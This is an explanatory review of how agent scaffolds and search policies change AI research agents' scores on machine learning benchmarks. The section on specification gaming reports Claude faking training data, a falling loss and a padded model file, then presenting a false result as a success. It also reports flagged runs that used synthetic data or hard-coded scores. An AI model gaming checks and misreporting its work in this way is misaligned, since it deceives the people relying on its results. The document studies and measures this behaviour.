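# How much agent scaffolding changes performance on open-ended machine learning research tasks

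## What a scaffold does and how research agents are scored

An AI research agent is a language model joined to a scaffold, the software that prompts the model, gives it tools, runs the code it writes and organises its attempts at a task. Many papers call the scaffold a harness. Open-ended machine learning tasks have no single right answer, so the agent tries to get the highest score it can on a measure such as accuracy on unseen data before it runs out of time or attempts. Two agents built on the same model can score quite differently, and researchers disagree about how much the scaffold matters.

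### From a single call to an agent

A call to a language model takes in text and returns text. The model can write a Python program that trains a classifier, but the call doesn't run it. If the program refers to a column that the data file lacks, the model gets no error message and no chance to fix the mistake. On the next call, the model has no record of the program unless other software includes it in the prompt.

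Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, built a simple chat-style scaffold that fills these gaps. The model only writes text, and an outer program does the rest. The program prompts the model with the task description and an overview of the data, made up of a directory tree, column statistics and the first lines of text files. The model replies with a complete script, and the program runs it and checks the resulting predictions file. After a failure, the program sends back the reason, the truncated output and a note on whether the script crashed by itself or the system killed it for using too much memory. The model must then return the whole script, corrected. The loop continues until a valid file exists or six hours have passed.

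### Four designs

The act-and-observe loop leaves most decisions to the model. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a model alternate between reasoning and acting. At each step the model reads its context, which records all its earlier steps and their results, and writes either an action or a thought. An action is carried out in the environment and returns an observation. A thought is free text that has no outside effect but stays in the context and can guide later steps. In one experiment, the model answered questions using three actions: search Wikipedia, look up a string on the page, or finish with an answer. With actions like "open this file" and "run this script" instead, the same loop becomes a research agent. The model picks every action, including the one that ends the run, and the scaffold only executes it and adds the result to the context.

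In this loop, Yao and colleagues saw the model repeat the same thoughts and actions without finding a way out. A long run also eventually fills the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can read at once, because everything goes into it. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, gave the filling of the context window as a reason for a different design.

AIDE, short for AI-Driven Exploration, treats machine learning engineering as an optimisation problem. Every candidate program *s* has a score *h(s)* that one can measure without knowing how the program came about, and the aim is to find the program with the highest score. The scaffold keeps all candidates as nodes of a tree and records which grew out of which; this is tree search. A search policy chooses the node to work on next, and an operator is the kind of change the model then makes. AIDE has three operators (draft,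 debug and improve), and its policy is a fixed rule. A run goes like this:

1. *Draft.* Until the tree holds a set number of first attempts, the model outlines a short plan and writes a new single-file program. Each draft becomes the root of its own branch.
2. *Run and read the score.* The scaffold executes each new program. The program itself holds back part of the training data and computes a validation score on it. As Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, describe, a further model call reads the terminal output and returns the score and a flag for failure.
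3. *Debug.* Once the drafts exist, failed programs come first. The model receives the code and the error log of one of them and writes a repaired version. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) adds that AIDE picks at random among the failed programs at the ends of branches. A depth limit caps the number of repairs in a row; Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, set it to 20.
4. *Improve.* If there is nothing to debug, the policy normally takes the valid program with the best validation score, and the model proposes exactly one change to it, such as a different optimiser. With only one change, any movement in the score is easy to trace.
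5. *Submit.* When the budget runs out, AIDE submits the program with the best validation score.

The prompts stay short because they include a summary of earlier ideas and their scores instead of the full logs. The table below shows a short run on an imaginary task, predicting which customers will cancel a subscription. The policy requires three drafts, and all the numbers are invented.

| Node | Parent | Operator and change | Validation accuracy | Hidden-test accuracy |
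|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Draft: decision trees | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 2 | none | Draft: neural network | crash | none |
| 3 | none | Draft: logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 2 | Debug: correct an array shape | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 4 | Improve: add new input features | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 5 | Improve: add dropout, a guard against overfitting | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Node 2 crashes, but AIDE writes its third draft before debugging it. The repair attempt is node 4. If node 4 had also crashed, AIDE would have tried another repair, and so on down to the depth limit, after which it would have given up on the branch. But node 4 works and has the best validation score so far, so AIDE builds node 5 from it, and then node 6 from node 5. Node 6 does slightly worse on the validation data, so a seventh step would return to node 5 and try a different change. If time runs out now, AIDE submits node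 5, although node 6 is better on the hidden test data, which the agent never sees.

In AIDE, the rule chooses which program to work on and which operator to use, while the model decides what to change. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy of always building on the current best program can get stuck when small changes no longer improve it. They also report that AIDE fell short on tasks with larger codebases and on tasks where a single improvement took several steps of interaction.

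In a coding agent such as Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode, by contrast, the model reads and writes files and runs commands itself within one continuing session. This is broadly the ReAct loop with a file system and a command line as the environment. Much of the difference is that developers now train models specifically to use tools, whereas Yao and colleagues had to show a model without that training a few worked examples of the loop. Brilliantov and colleagues built a coding agent called Malena on top of OpenCode. In Malena, a single session covers the whole time budget, and the model decides which approaches to try, when to drop one and when to register a set of predictions for grading. If the model ends its turn early, the scaffold sends it a short message with the time remaining.

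Even this scaffold, which its designers call minimal, restricts the commands the model may run, stops programs shortly before they run out of memory, reports how busy the processors are and manages long jobs in the background. Every agent in this literature has a scaffold, though some scaffolds do less than others.

A multi-agent pipeline divides the work among several model sessions. The programmer usually fixes the roles and communication channels in advance, and each session makes its own choices within them. In the hierarchical form, one session plans and assigns parts of the work to subagents. In the peer form, several sessions work on the same task in parallel. Brilliantov and colleagues tried both. For the peer form, they ran three copies of Malena on one machine, with an optional tool for messaging each other. Parallel sessions can test more ideas in the same number of hours, but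 they compete for the same hardware unless someone adds more.

### The tasks

The standard tasks come from Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. For MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues narrowed 5,673 completed competitions to 75, which they screened by hand. They rated 22 as low in complexity, which means an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding model training. Another 38 are medium, and the 15 rated high would take more than ten hours. The agent gets the competition's description and data, has 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor (GPU), and must deliver a file of predictions. It can check the file's format but does not learn its score. Kaggle often keeps its test answers secret, so for many competitions Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the public training data. They then ranked the agent's score on the leaderboard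 of the original human competitors.

Such tasks come with clean data and a clear metric, but Chan and colleagues point out that finding the data and the metric is often part of the problem in real research. Some tasks were also prepared incorrectly, and Brilliantov and colleagues had to repair four competitions. One of these asks for the outlines of structures in kidney images, and the agent's files included the outlines for the test images.

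Other benchmarks give the agent a working research codebase and score how much it improves on a known result. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) has 18 such tasks in ten areas of machine learning, including privacy, fairness and continual learning. An agent has 100 steps, each of which is one run of the task's validation command, so reasoning between runs does not count toward the limit. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026) takes its tasks from published research repositories and keeps their differing structures, frameworks and dependencies, which the agent has to work through before it can improve anything. NatureBench, which Brilliantov and colleagues used alongside MLE-bench, uses published results from Nature-family journals as targets. Its agents can check their scores as often as they like, and this feedback is not available in MLE-bench.

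A smaller group of tasks compares agents with human experts who have their own time limits. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, built RE-Bench, which has seven research engineering tasks. One task is to speed up a small GPU program, and another is to train GPT-2, an early language model, to answer questions. Jiang and colleagues report that AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview model was ahead of the experts within the first six hours, but that the experts eventually caught up. They developed AIDE and chose which outside results to present, so this comparison should be read with some caution. Still, the experts' catching up shows that a ranking depends on how much time is allowed.

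### The scores

The usual measure on Kaggle tasks is the medal rate, the share of attempts whose score would have earned at least a bronze medal. Bronze goes to the top 40% in competitions with fewer than 250 teams, the top 100 teams in those with 250 to 999, and the top 10% in larger ones. An agent that climbs from the 20th to the 80th percentile of a large competition still earns no medal, so Brilliantov and colleagues also report the percentile, the percentage of human entries that the agent beats.

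Medal rates depend heavily on how many attempts count. Chan and colleagues report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a competition wins a medal. If *c* out of *n* recorded runs won one, the estimate for that competition is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

and the benchmark figure is the average over competitions. With AIDE, the model GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions on one attempt and 17.0% on six, about what the stronger o1-preview managed on one (16.9%). A scaffold that makes six attempts inside a single run could therefore pass for a better model, provided that it submitted the right one.

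That condition is often not met. The self-selected score is the hidden-test score of the submission that looked best on validation data. The oracle score is the best hidden-test score of any submission in the run, which can be identified only with the test answers. The selection gap is the oracle score minus the self-selected score. In the invented run above, the oracle score is 0.84 and the self-selected score is 0.81, so the gap is 0.03. Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4o with AIDE sometimes had fewer medals after more hours, because AIDE does not always choose its best program. Brilliantov and colleagues measured a gap of 6.8 percentile points for a design that makes independent attempts and keeps the one with the best validation score. A user would get the self-selected score, so comparing one agent's oracle score with another's self-selected score unfairly favors the first agent.

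Medals make no sense for tasks that start from a research codebase. Zou and colleagues use a normalised improvement instead:

$$I=\max\left(0,\ \frac{a-b}{r}\right)$$

Here *a* is the agent's result and *b* the baseline's, both on the task's own metric and the hidden test data, and *r* is the distance between the metric's best and worst theoretical values, which is 1 for accuracy. Raising accuracy from 0.70 to 0.75 therefore scores 0.05, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.97 scores 0.02 even though it removes two fifths of the remaining errors. Equal scores on different tasks may therefore not be equally hard to achieve. Because scores cannot fall below zero, an agent that damages the baseline gets the same score as one that leaves it unchanged. Zou and colleagues add a pairwise win rate, which counts how often one agent beats another on the raw metric, regardless of the margin.

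### Why one run is not enough

An agent will rarely get the same score twice on the same task. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a second run begins from different drafts, and small differences can grow as later programs build on earlier ones. Model training adds further variation. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) found that even with no agent involved, the sampling of data, the random starting values of a model's parameters and the choice of training settings all shift results markedly. On Kaggle tasks, a slight difference in score can determine whether an agent earns a medal.

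Researchers therefore repeat each run and report a confidence interval, a range that reflects how far the average could have moved by chance. Brilliantov and colleagues average the runs of each task, then average over tasks, so that every task counts equally. To get the interval, they redraw runs at random from those available for each task, recompute the average, and repeat this many times to see how widely the results spread. Malena had a medal rate of 55.7% on 14 tasks, with a 95% interval from 48.2% to 62.9%, so a rival agent's score of 60% would be little reason to prefer it. The procedure keeps the tasks fixed, so the interval does not cover uncertainty about how the agent would do on other tasks.

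To compare two scaffolds, Brilliantov and colleagues subtract one's score from the other's on each task and compute an interval for the average difference. This cancels out differences in difficulty between tasks and so narrows the interval. They call a difference statistically significant if the interval excludes zero. Such precision takes a lot of compute. A single pass through MLE-bench at 24 hours per task takes 1,800 GPU-hours, and published results rarely use more than three runs per task.

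### Three questions about scaffolds

Isolating a scaffold's effect requires a matched comparison, in which the model, hardware, time budget and tasks are the same and only the scaffold differs. Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o with three scaffolds and got medal rates from 0.8% to 8.7%. Brilliantov and colleagues, working with models from 2026, found no significant gain from adding more scaffolding to a coding agent. These results can both be right if there is a strong interaction, meaning that a scaffold's effect depends heavily on the model it is used with.

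It is often hard to tell how much of the measured failure is due to the scaffold and how much to the model. One of the agents that Chan and colleagues tested kept opening files thousands of lines long until its context window was full. The model opened the files, but the scaffold set no sensible limit on how much text came back. Chan and colleagues changed the scaffold to truncate such output, which suggests the scaffold was at fault, but a model that avoided opening such long files would not have needed the change.

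It is unclear whether the gains from scaffolds shrink as models improve. Jiang and colleagues designed AIDE around models that could not run their own code and soon ran out of room for a record of past attempts. Coding agents now run their own code, and context windows have grown to a million tokens (word fragments), so parts of the older scaffolds may have become redundant. But stronger models may also make better use of scaffolds. Comparing published medal rates from different years cannot distinguish these possibilities, because models, scaffolds and hardware all changed together.

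## Experiments that swap the whole scaffold and keep the model

A matched comparison of two complete scaffolds measures the combined effect of all their differences, including prompts, tools, search method, and basic settings such as how long a run lasts and whether the model can end it. These basic settings explain part of the differences in published results.

### GPT-4o under three scaffolds in 2024

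Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4o on MLE-bench with AIDE and with two general-purpose scaffolds in which the model acts by calling tools. One is MLAB, the research agent from an older benchmark called MLAgentBench, and the other comes from OpenHands, an open-source platform for software agents. Chan and colleagues then kept AIDE and changed the model. The medal rates below are from the benchmark's code repository, which OpenAI maintains, and the other two columns are from the paper. The paper's medal rates for GPT-4o differ slightly (8.7% with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB).

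| Scaffold | Model | Medal rate | Valid submissions | Better than the median human entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | GPT-4o | 8.6% | 54.9% | 14.4% |
| OpenHands | GPT-4o | 4.9% | 52.0% | 7.1% |
| MLAB | GPT-4o | 1.6% | 44.3% | 1.9% |
| AIDE | o1-preview | 17.1% | 82.8% | 29.4% |
| AIDE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.6% | 51.1% | 12.9% |
| AIDE | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.3% | 27.3% | 6.7% |

Moving GPT-4o from OpenHands to AIDE raised the medal rate by 3.7 percentage points, and replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview under AIDE raised it by another 8.5. AIDE and OpenHands produced valid files about equally often, but on the paper's figures about 16% of AIDE's valid files won a medal, compared with 8% for OpenHands and 2% for MLAB. By contrast, roughly half of the gain from o1-preview came from having more valid files.

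The direction of the scaffold effect is clear, but its size is less certain. OpenHands and MLAB each had three runs per competition, or 225 attempts, so the paper's medal rates amount to about ten medals for OpenHands and two for MLAB. AIDE's medal rate is eleven times MLAB's in the paper but five times MLAB's in the repository.

Chan and colleagues also noticed that OpenHands and MLAB tended to end their runs early, sometimes within minutes, although the prompt told the model to keep improving its score for the full 24 hours. They had reworded MLAB's "final answer" tool to discourage this. AIDE doesn't let the model choose when to stop, and keeps asking for improvements until time runs out or the tree holds 500 programs. Some unknown part of AIDE's lead therefore comes from running longer, which any scaffold could do if it kept the model from stopping early.

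The scaffolds also received unequal preparation. AIDE's developers built it for Kaggle competitions, and Chan and colleagues adapted it further, for example by making it count a program as failed if it wrote no submission file. They did not change OpenHands's tools or behaviour. They also capped OpenHands at 500 steps and 100 GiB of memory on a machine with 440 GB, and some runs under all three scaffolds failed because they ran out of memory or disk space. The comparison was close to matched, but a week spent tuning OpenHands might have narrowed the gap.

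### GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on research code

The Algorithmic Research Group ran a larger experiment for *DeltaML-Bench*, published in August 2026. The benchmark's 48 tasks come from a pool of about 380 machine learning papers with public code. In each task, the agent receives the paper, code, data and published score, and tries to beat that score. Checkers spent 15 to 20 minutes on each repository to confirm that training would start on a single GPU. They did not confirm that the code reproduced the published result, so some baselines may be harder to reach than others for reasons unrelated to research skill.

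A run succeeds if it beats the published score. The size of the improvement is

$$S = 100\times\frac{M_{\text{agent}}-M_{\text{baseline}}}{M_{\text{baseline}}}$$

where *M* is the task's own metric. For error measures, where lower is better, the sign of the numerator is reversed, and a run that fails to beat the baseline scores zero. This scale treats tasks very differently. An agent that starts from a published accuracy of 93.94% can improve by at most 6.5%, while an agent that halves an error scores 50%.

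One of the two scaffolds, Modular, is a standard tool-use scaffold adapted from METR's work on RE-Bench. It has separate modules for building the prompt, calling the model, checking or choosing among its outputs, and executing actions. The other, ARG, is the group's own tree search. It keeps several lines of work open, can return to an earlier one, prompts the model to analyse failures, and selects what goes into the context. Every run had one H100 GPU and a cap of 100 million tokens. Each pair of model and scaffold ran four times on every task with a six-hour limit, and another two times with a twelve-hour limit.

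| Model | Scaffold | Runs | Success rate | Mean improvement | Runs flagged for gaming | Hours used | Tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Modular | 4 × 6 h | 9.4% | 2.6% | 10.9% | 4.2 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | ARG | 4 × 6 h | 33.9% | 10.3% | 0% | 2.4 | 10.3 |
| GPT-5 | Modular | 2 × 12 h | 15.6% | 2.7% | 9.4% | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5 | ARG | 2 × 12 h | 49.0% | 10.1% | 0% | 3.4 | 16.1 |
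| Claude Sonnet 4 | Modular | 4 × 6 h | 24.5% | 3.2% | 33.3% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | ARG | 4 × 6 h | 30.2% | 6.2% | 0% | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Modular | 2 × 12 h | 22.9% | 1.8% | 47.9% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | ARG | 2 × 12 h | 19.8% | 5.4% | 0% | 0.8 | 2.9 |

ARG more than tripled GPT-5's success rate in both settings. It raised Claude's by 5.7 points in the six-hour setting and lowered it by 3.1 points in the twelve-hour setting. The scaffold's effect depended so strongly on the model that the ranking reversed, with Claude well ahead of GPT-5 under Modular but behind it under ARG.

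The breakdown by field shows the same contrast. In the six-hour setting, GPT-5 gained in all five fields, including computer vision (from 6.5% to 23.9%) and time series (from 6.2% to 40.6%). Claude gained only on the nine tabular and miscellaneous tasks, where its success rate rose from 25.0% to 52.8%, and on the benchmark's only language task. Its success rate fell slightly in vision and time series and did not change in graph learning.

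These results call for caution because the Algorithmic Research Group built both the benchmark and the winning scaffold, and compared that scaffold with only one other. ARG's iteration limits, debugging depth and timeouts varied from task to task, which could amount to tuning that Modular did not receive. The group also did not test ARG with one part removed at a time, so it is unclear whether the tree, the failure analysis, the memory management or something else was responsible for its better results.

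### GPT-5 had the time but not the results

Extra compute cannot easily explain GPT-5's gain. In the six-hour setting, its Modular runs lasted almost twice as long as its ARG runs and used slightly more tokens, but succeeded less than a third as often.

On seven of the 48 tasks, GPT-5's Modular runs averaged nearly the full six hours, and none of those 28 runs succeeded. Under ARG, GPT-5 beat the baseline in 13 of 28 runs on the same tasks. One plausible explanation is that the model under Modular ran out of time before it had a finished solution, whereas a tree search that produces complete candidates throughout nearly always has something to submit. *DeltaML-Bench* does not report how many runs ended without a submission, so this is a guess. If it's right, a large share of the scaffold effect comes from having a solution ready to submit, and instructing the model under Modular to save a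 working solution early might close much of the gap.

### How early stopping can look like a scaffold effect

Claude's runs under Modular had the opposite problem, ending after an average of 1.2 of the six available hours. An agent can submit at any time, but submitting locks the task, so an agent that finishes early can't use the remaining time to improve its result.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of finding an improvement in each hour of work, whatever scaffold it uses. With a scaffold that lets it stop after 1.2 hours, it will succeed about 12% of the time (1 − 0.9^1.2). With one that keeps it working for six hours, it will succeed about 47% of the time (1 − 0.9^6). The second success rate is about four times as high, although the model's search is no better in any given hour. Anyone who uses the two scaffolds as they are will get this benefit from the second, but it comes from a stopping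 rule that a programmer could add in a few lines, not from tree search.

Claude's runs under the two scaffolds differed more in tokens than in hours. Its ARG runs were also short, at 1.7 hours, but they used 9.0 million tokens each, about eight times the 1.1 million used under Modular. ARG made far more model calls per hour.

Four Modular runs used 4.4 million tokens in total, about half as many as one ARG run. According to the per-task results, at least one of the four beat the baseline on 23 of the 48 tasks (48%), while a single ARG run did so 30.2% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors Modular, because someone has to pick out the successful run and discard any that cheated, and four runs occupy a GPU for nearly five hours, compared with 1.7 hours for one ARG run. Still, on tokens alone, repeating Modular seems to have been at least as good a use of Claude as running the more elaborate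 scaffold once.

Claude's six-hour success rates are also less certain than they look. Claude succeeded in 58 of 192 runs under ARG and 47 of 192 under Modular. But nine of the 47 Modular successes are on three tasks where the recorded average improvement is zero, and four of those nine are on an industrial inspection task where the audit flagged every run as gamed. The opposite error appears on a task using California housing data, where Claude has no successes under Modular but an average improvement of 34.6%. These discrepancies are about as large as ARG's lead. Claude's higher mean improvement under ARG (6.2% against 3.2%), which was statistically significant in the six-hour setting, is better evidence that ARG helped it.

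### Longer runs or more of them

Four six-hour runs and two twelve-hour runs both total 24 scheduled hours per task, so comparing them might show whether a few long attempts work better than many short ones. For GPT-5 with ARG, switching from the six-hour runs to the twelve-hour runs raised the success rate per run from 33.9% to 49.0% but lowered the share of tasks with at least one success from 62.5% to 56.2%. Long runs may therefore be better for someone who can make only one attempt, and short runs for someone who can make several and check which one worked.

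An experiment by Chan and colleagues fits that pattern. When they gave GPT-4o with AIDE 100 hours on each competition and raised the limit on programs tenfold, its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. Six separate 24-hour attempts did better, at 17.0%, but they took 144 hours in all, and that figure counts only the best of the six, chosen after scoring.

The "twelve-hour" ARG runs in *DeltaML-Bench* were much shorter than twelve hours. With GPT-5 they averaged 3.4 hours, and no task averaged more than 6.7. With Claude they averaged 0.8 hours, less than half the length of its "six-hour" runs, and token use fell from 9.0 to 2.9 million. Claude's success rate also fell, from 30.2% to 19.8%, but this is little evidence of how well it handles long runs because, for whatever reason, it did less work in the "twelve-hour" runs.

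GPT-5's ARG run times also change abruptly halfway through the benchmark's alphabetical task list. In the six-hour setting, none of the first 24 tasks averaged more than 46 minutes per run, and none of the last 24 averaged less than three hours. Alphabetical order is unrelated to difficulty, so the most likely explanation is that the group ran the two halves under different limits. In the first half, GPT-5's success rate rose from 34 of 96 runs in the six-hour setting to 24 of 48 in the twelve-hour setting, yet all but one of those tasks still averaged under 75 minutes per run. Success improved about as much on tasks whose runs barely lengthened as on tasks whose runs did lengthen. With so few runs, chance could explain much of the change, as could some setting that the group altered between the two experiments. The group cautions that run length and number of attempts changed together, so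 the comparison cannot isolate the effect of either.

### A few tasks carry the averages

In each of the eight configurations, the five best tasks account for between 58.0% and 97.8% of the total improvement. In six of the eight, the median task shows no improvement. GPT-5's mean gain of 10.3% under ARG in the six-hour setting therefore does not indicate what a user would typically get.

One run accounted for about 15% of the total improvement across all 48 tasks. It was the only one of GPT-5's four ARG runs on SumMe, a video summarisation task, to succeed. The average improvement over the four runs was 73.2%, so the successful run must have beaten the baseline by 293%.

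Modular's average depends on an even stranger result. The benchmark's language task asks for summaries of news articles and scores them with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary on a scale up to 100. The published baseline is 27.4. One of GPT-5's four Modular runs beat it, and the average improvement over the four is 66.241%. The successful run must therefore have improved on the baseline by 264.96%, for a score of exactly 100. No summariser reproduces the reference summaries perfectly without having seen them, so either the run had access to them or the scoring went wrong. That run accounts for more than half of GPT-5's total improvement under Modular. Without it, the mean falls from 2.6% to about 1.2%, and ARG's advantage is larger than in the published averages.

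Such cases affect success rates less, because each run counts once no matter how far it beats the baseline. Success rates are therefore safer to quote from this benchmark.

### Gaming under one scaffold and not the other

Specification gaming means raising the measured score without achieving the intended goal. To detect it, the Algorithmic Research Group scanned submitted code for hard-coded results, looked for signs of real training such as saved model files and a falling loss, and had a language model grade the full log of each run. This audit flagged 9.4% to 47.9% of runs under Modular and none of the 576 runs scheduled under ARG.

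In one run under Modular, Claude tried to improve a model that predicts molecular properties. It read the code and formed a sensible plan, then lost hours to missing packages, mismatched array shapes and training jobs that timed out. After four and a half hours, even importing PyTorch, the standard deep learning library, hung the machine. Claude then wrote a program that generated random data with target values centred on the baseline error. The program also overstated the number of training batches, faked a drop in the loss and padded the saved model with random numbers to pass the file-size check. Claude reported an error of 0.0264 against the baseline's 0.065 and described the run as a success.

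Of the 45 flagged runs that the group classified, the agent replaced the real data with synthetic data in 23, swapped the required model for a trivial one in 15 and returned hard-coded scores in 12. Some runs involved more than one of these. Repeated technical failures came before the gaming in 89% of cases.

The group also reports that gaming is concentrated after 60% of the budget is gone, which would suggest time pressure, but the run times don't fit that explanation well. On the news summary task, the audit flagged all four of Claude's Modular runs, which lasted about 15 minutes on average.

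It is unclear why none of ARG's 576 runs were flagged. A tree search can abandon a broken branch and start again elsewhere, which may spare the model the kind of dead end that preceded the fabricated data. Or the audit may work less well on ARG's logs. The group did not measure how often its audit misses gaming or raises false alarms, and the audit passed the run with the perfect ROUGE-L score. The absence of flagged runs is surprising enough to deserve an independent check in which people read a sample of the logs.

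### Whether the ranking holds on other tasks

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tree search also beats an act-and-observe loop with other models. It used 20 tasks from published machine learning papers, including predicting molecular properties, answering questions and forecasting time series. Agents got no starting code and had to try to match the best published result. Each run had a limit of 24 hours and one H200 GPU, and each agent had at least ten runs per task.

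They compared three scaffolds. The one-shot scaffold lets the model write a single program with no chance to revise it. The greedy scaffold is a tree search with improved versions of AIDE's operators, and the third is a ReAct loop with command-line tools. To combine tasks, they use a score that runs from 0 for the worst result any agent obtained to 1 for the best published result:

$$\text{NS}=\frac{\phi(s)-\phi(s_{\text{worst}})}{\phi(s_{\text{published}})-\phi(s_{\text{worst}})},\qquad \phi(s)=-\log_{10}|s-s_{\text{perfect}}|$$

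The logarithm gives more weight to progress close to the ceiling. If the worst agent reaches an accuracy of 0.50 and the published record is 0.95, an agent at 0.90 scores 0.70, whereas a linear scale would give it 0.89. Runs without a valid submission count as zero. Fewer than 60% of runs produced one, so reliability strongly affects the averages.

Greedy search did far better than one-shot for both GPT-4o and CWM, an open model trained for code. This is expected, because the one-shot agent cannot fix a crash. GPT-4o also did better with greedy search than with ReAct, but CWM did better with ReAct. Greedy search won most of the pairings that Lupidi and colleagues tested, and it produced most of the 1.58% of runs that beat the published record. But the greedy and ReAct scaffolds run in different software with different prompts, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the search method.

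Specialised tasks give a weaker test of scaffolding. In *ReX-MLE*, Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar (2025) ran GPT-5 on 20 medical imaging challenges, such as outlining strokes in brain scans, for up to 24 hours per challenge. They used AIDE and two newer scaffolds, ML-Master and R&D-Agent. ML-Master uses Monte Carlo tree search, which balances promising branches against less explored ones. R&D-Agent divides the work between a researcher role that proposes directions and a developer role that writes and repairs the code. They scored each agent by its percentile among up to ten of the best human competitors, a much harsher standard than a full Kaggle leaderboard.

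R&D-Agent averaged 12.15, AIDE 9.05 and ML-Master 4.53. Most individual results were zero, and four of the 20 challenges accounted for 88% of R&D-Agent's total, so a different selection of challenges could easily change the order. The order did change on 11 medical competitions from MLE-bench that the same researchers tried, where AIDE scored best on five, R&D-Agent on four and ML-Master on two.

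Kenia and colleagues also gave the agents the winning teams' written reports for ten of those competitions. Some scores rose and others fell, and the agents still trailed the human winners. For instance, AIDE's score rose from 0.807 to 0.910 on classifying catheter positions in chest X-rays, but fell from 0.366 to zero on a task that involves outlining organs in abdominal scans. Even with descriptions of the winning methods, the agents could not implement them. When a model cannot do the engineering a task requires under any of the scaffolds tested, comparing those scaffolds shows very little about which is best.

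## Experiments that change only the search strategy

Since 2025, several groups have run experiments that vary the search policy but keep the model and most of the surrounding software the same. In these experiments, the search policy has usually mattered less than the quality of the operators and the reliability of the scores that guide the search.

### Three ways to choose the next program

AIDE uses greedy search, which always builds on the program with the best validation score. In the invented run on cancelled subscriptions, AIDE would keep working on the neural network and never try to improve the decision trees it drafted at the start.

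Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), best known from programs that play board games, also gives credit to branches that the search has rarely visited. Starting at the root of the tree, it compares the branches by a formula called UCT (upper confidence bounds for trees):

$$\text{UCT}(v)=\bar{Q}(v)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n(v)}}$$

Here $\bar{Q}(v)$ is the mean score of the programs in branch *v*, rescaled so that the worst score so far is 0 and the best is 1. The number of programs in the branch is *n(v)*, *N* is the total over all branches, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The table applies the formula to the invented run, leaving out the program that crashed, so *N* is 5.

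| Branch | Scores so far | Rescaled mean | Exploration bonus (*c* = 1) | UCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 0.81 | 0.50 | 1.27 | 1.77 |
| Neural network | 0.83, 0.86, 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 1.60 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.00 | 1.27 | 1.27 |

MCTS therefore works on the decision trees next, although the neural networks have scored better. If the new program scores 0.84, the value for decision trees drops to 1.60, the value for neural networks rises to 1.64, and the search returns to the neural networks. With *c* = 0.5, it would have stayed with the neural networks throughout. Inside the chosen branch, the search repeats the comparison until it reaches a program with no descendants, and the model writes new versions of that program.

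Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs and picks parents partly at random. In the version that Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, describe, the chance of picking a program depends only on its rank $r_i$ among *N* programs, with 1 as the best:

$$P(i)=\frac{w_i}{w_1+w_2+\dots+w_N},\qquad w_i=(N+1-r_i)^{1/T}$$

With five programs and *T* = 1, the best program has a 33% chance of being chosen as a parent and the worst has a 7% chance. Lowering *T* to 0.5 changes these chances to 45% and 2%, and as *T* approaches zero the search becomes greedy. Once parents are chosen, the model either changes one (mutation) or combines two (crossover). Greedy search and MCTS, as described above, have no counterpart to crossover.

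### Better operators came before better search

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) set out to separate the search policy from the operators. They treated AIDE as a greedy policy with a set of operators, which let them use the same operators with MCTS or an evolutionary search without changing anything else. The experiments used MLE-bench Lite, a subset of 22 competitions, with 24 hours and one H200 GPU per run. Most runs used DeepSeek R1, an open model, and the main experiments also used OpenAI's o3.

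With AIDE's operators, the more advanced search policies did not perform better than greedy search by a statistically significant margin. Toledo and colleagues concluded that the operators were limiting performance. Choosing better programs to improve can't help much if the model writes much the same improvement whichever program it receives.

Their own agents, called AIRA, use a new set of operators with three main changes:

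- The prompt asks for simple solutions at first and for more advanced ones once a program already has several descendants.
- When drafting or improving, the model sees only the other attempts that started from the same program, which steers it away from repeating them. When debugging, it sees the whole chain of earlier repairs, so that it doesn't undo one fix with the next.
- The prompt tells reasoning models to think at length before answering. The new operators roughly doubled the text the model generated.

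The best combination of operators and search policy raised the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 39.6% to 47.7%. Greedy search with the new operators reached about 45.5%, which suggests the operators account for most of the rise. The remaining 2.2 points equal about half a medal across 22 competitions.

Changes to the setup for running experiments twice moved the medal rate about as much as the new operators and search policies, which together raised it by 8.1 points. Running AIDE inside AIRA-dojo, the software environment that Toledo and colleagues built for these experiments, raised its medal rate by 10.7 points over the published figure, perhaps partly because of better hardware. They also report that a later version of AIRA-dojo raised the best agents' medal rate to 55%.

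Choosing the final program by its validation score lowered the agents' medal rate by 9 to 13 points, depending on the search policy. This selection gap arose because the agents often found a program good enough for a medal but submitted a different one.

### Search with unreliable scores

Hambardzumyan and colleagues, many of whom had worked on AIRA, later argued that noisy scores had confounded the finding about search policies. AIRA's programs evaluated themselves, so a bug could inflate a program's score, the scaffold could misread the output, and a program could look good because it happened to split the data favourably. Any search policy that follows such scores will spend effort on the wrong branches, so a policy that would do better with accurate scores may show no advantage.

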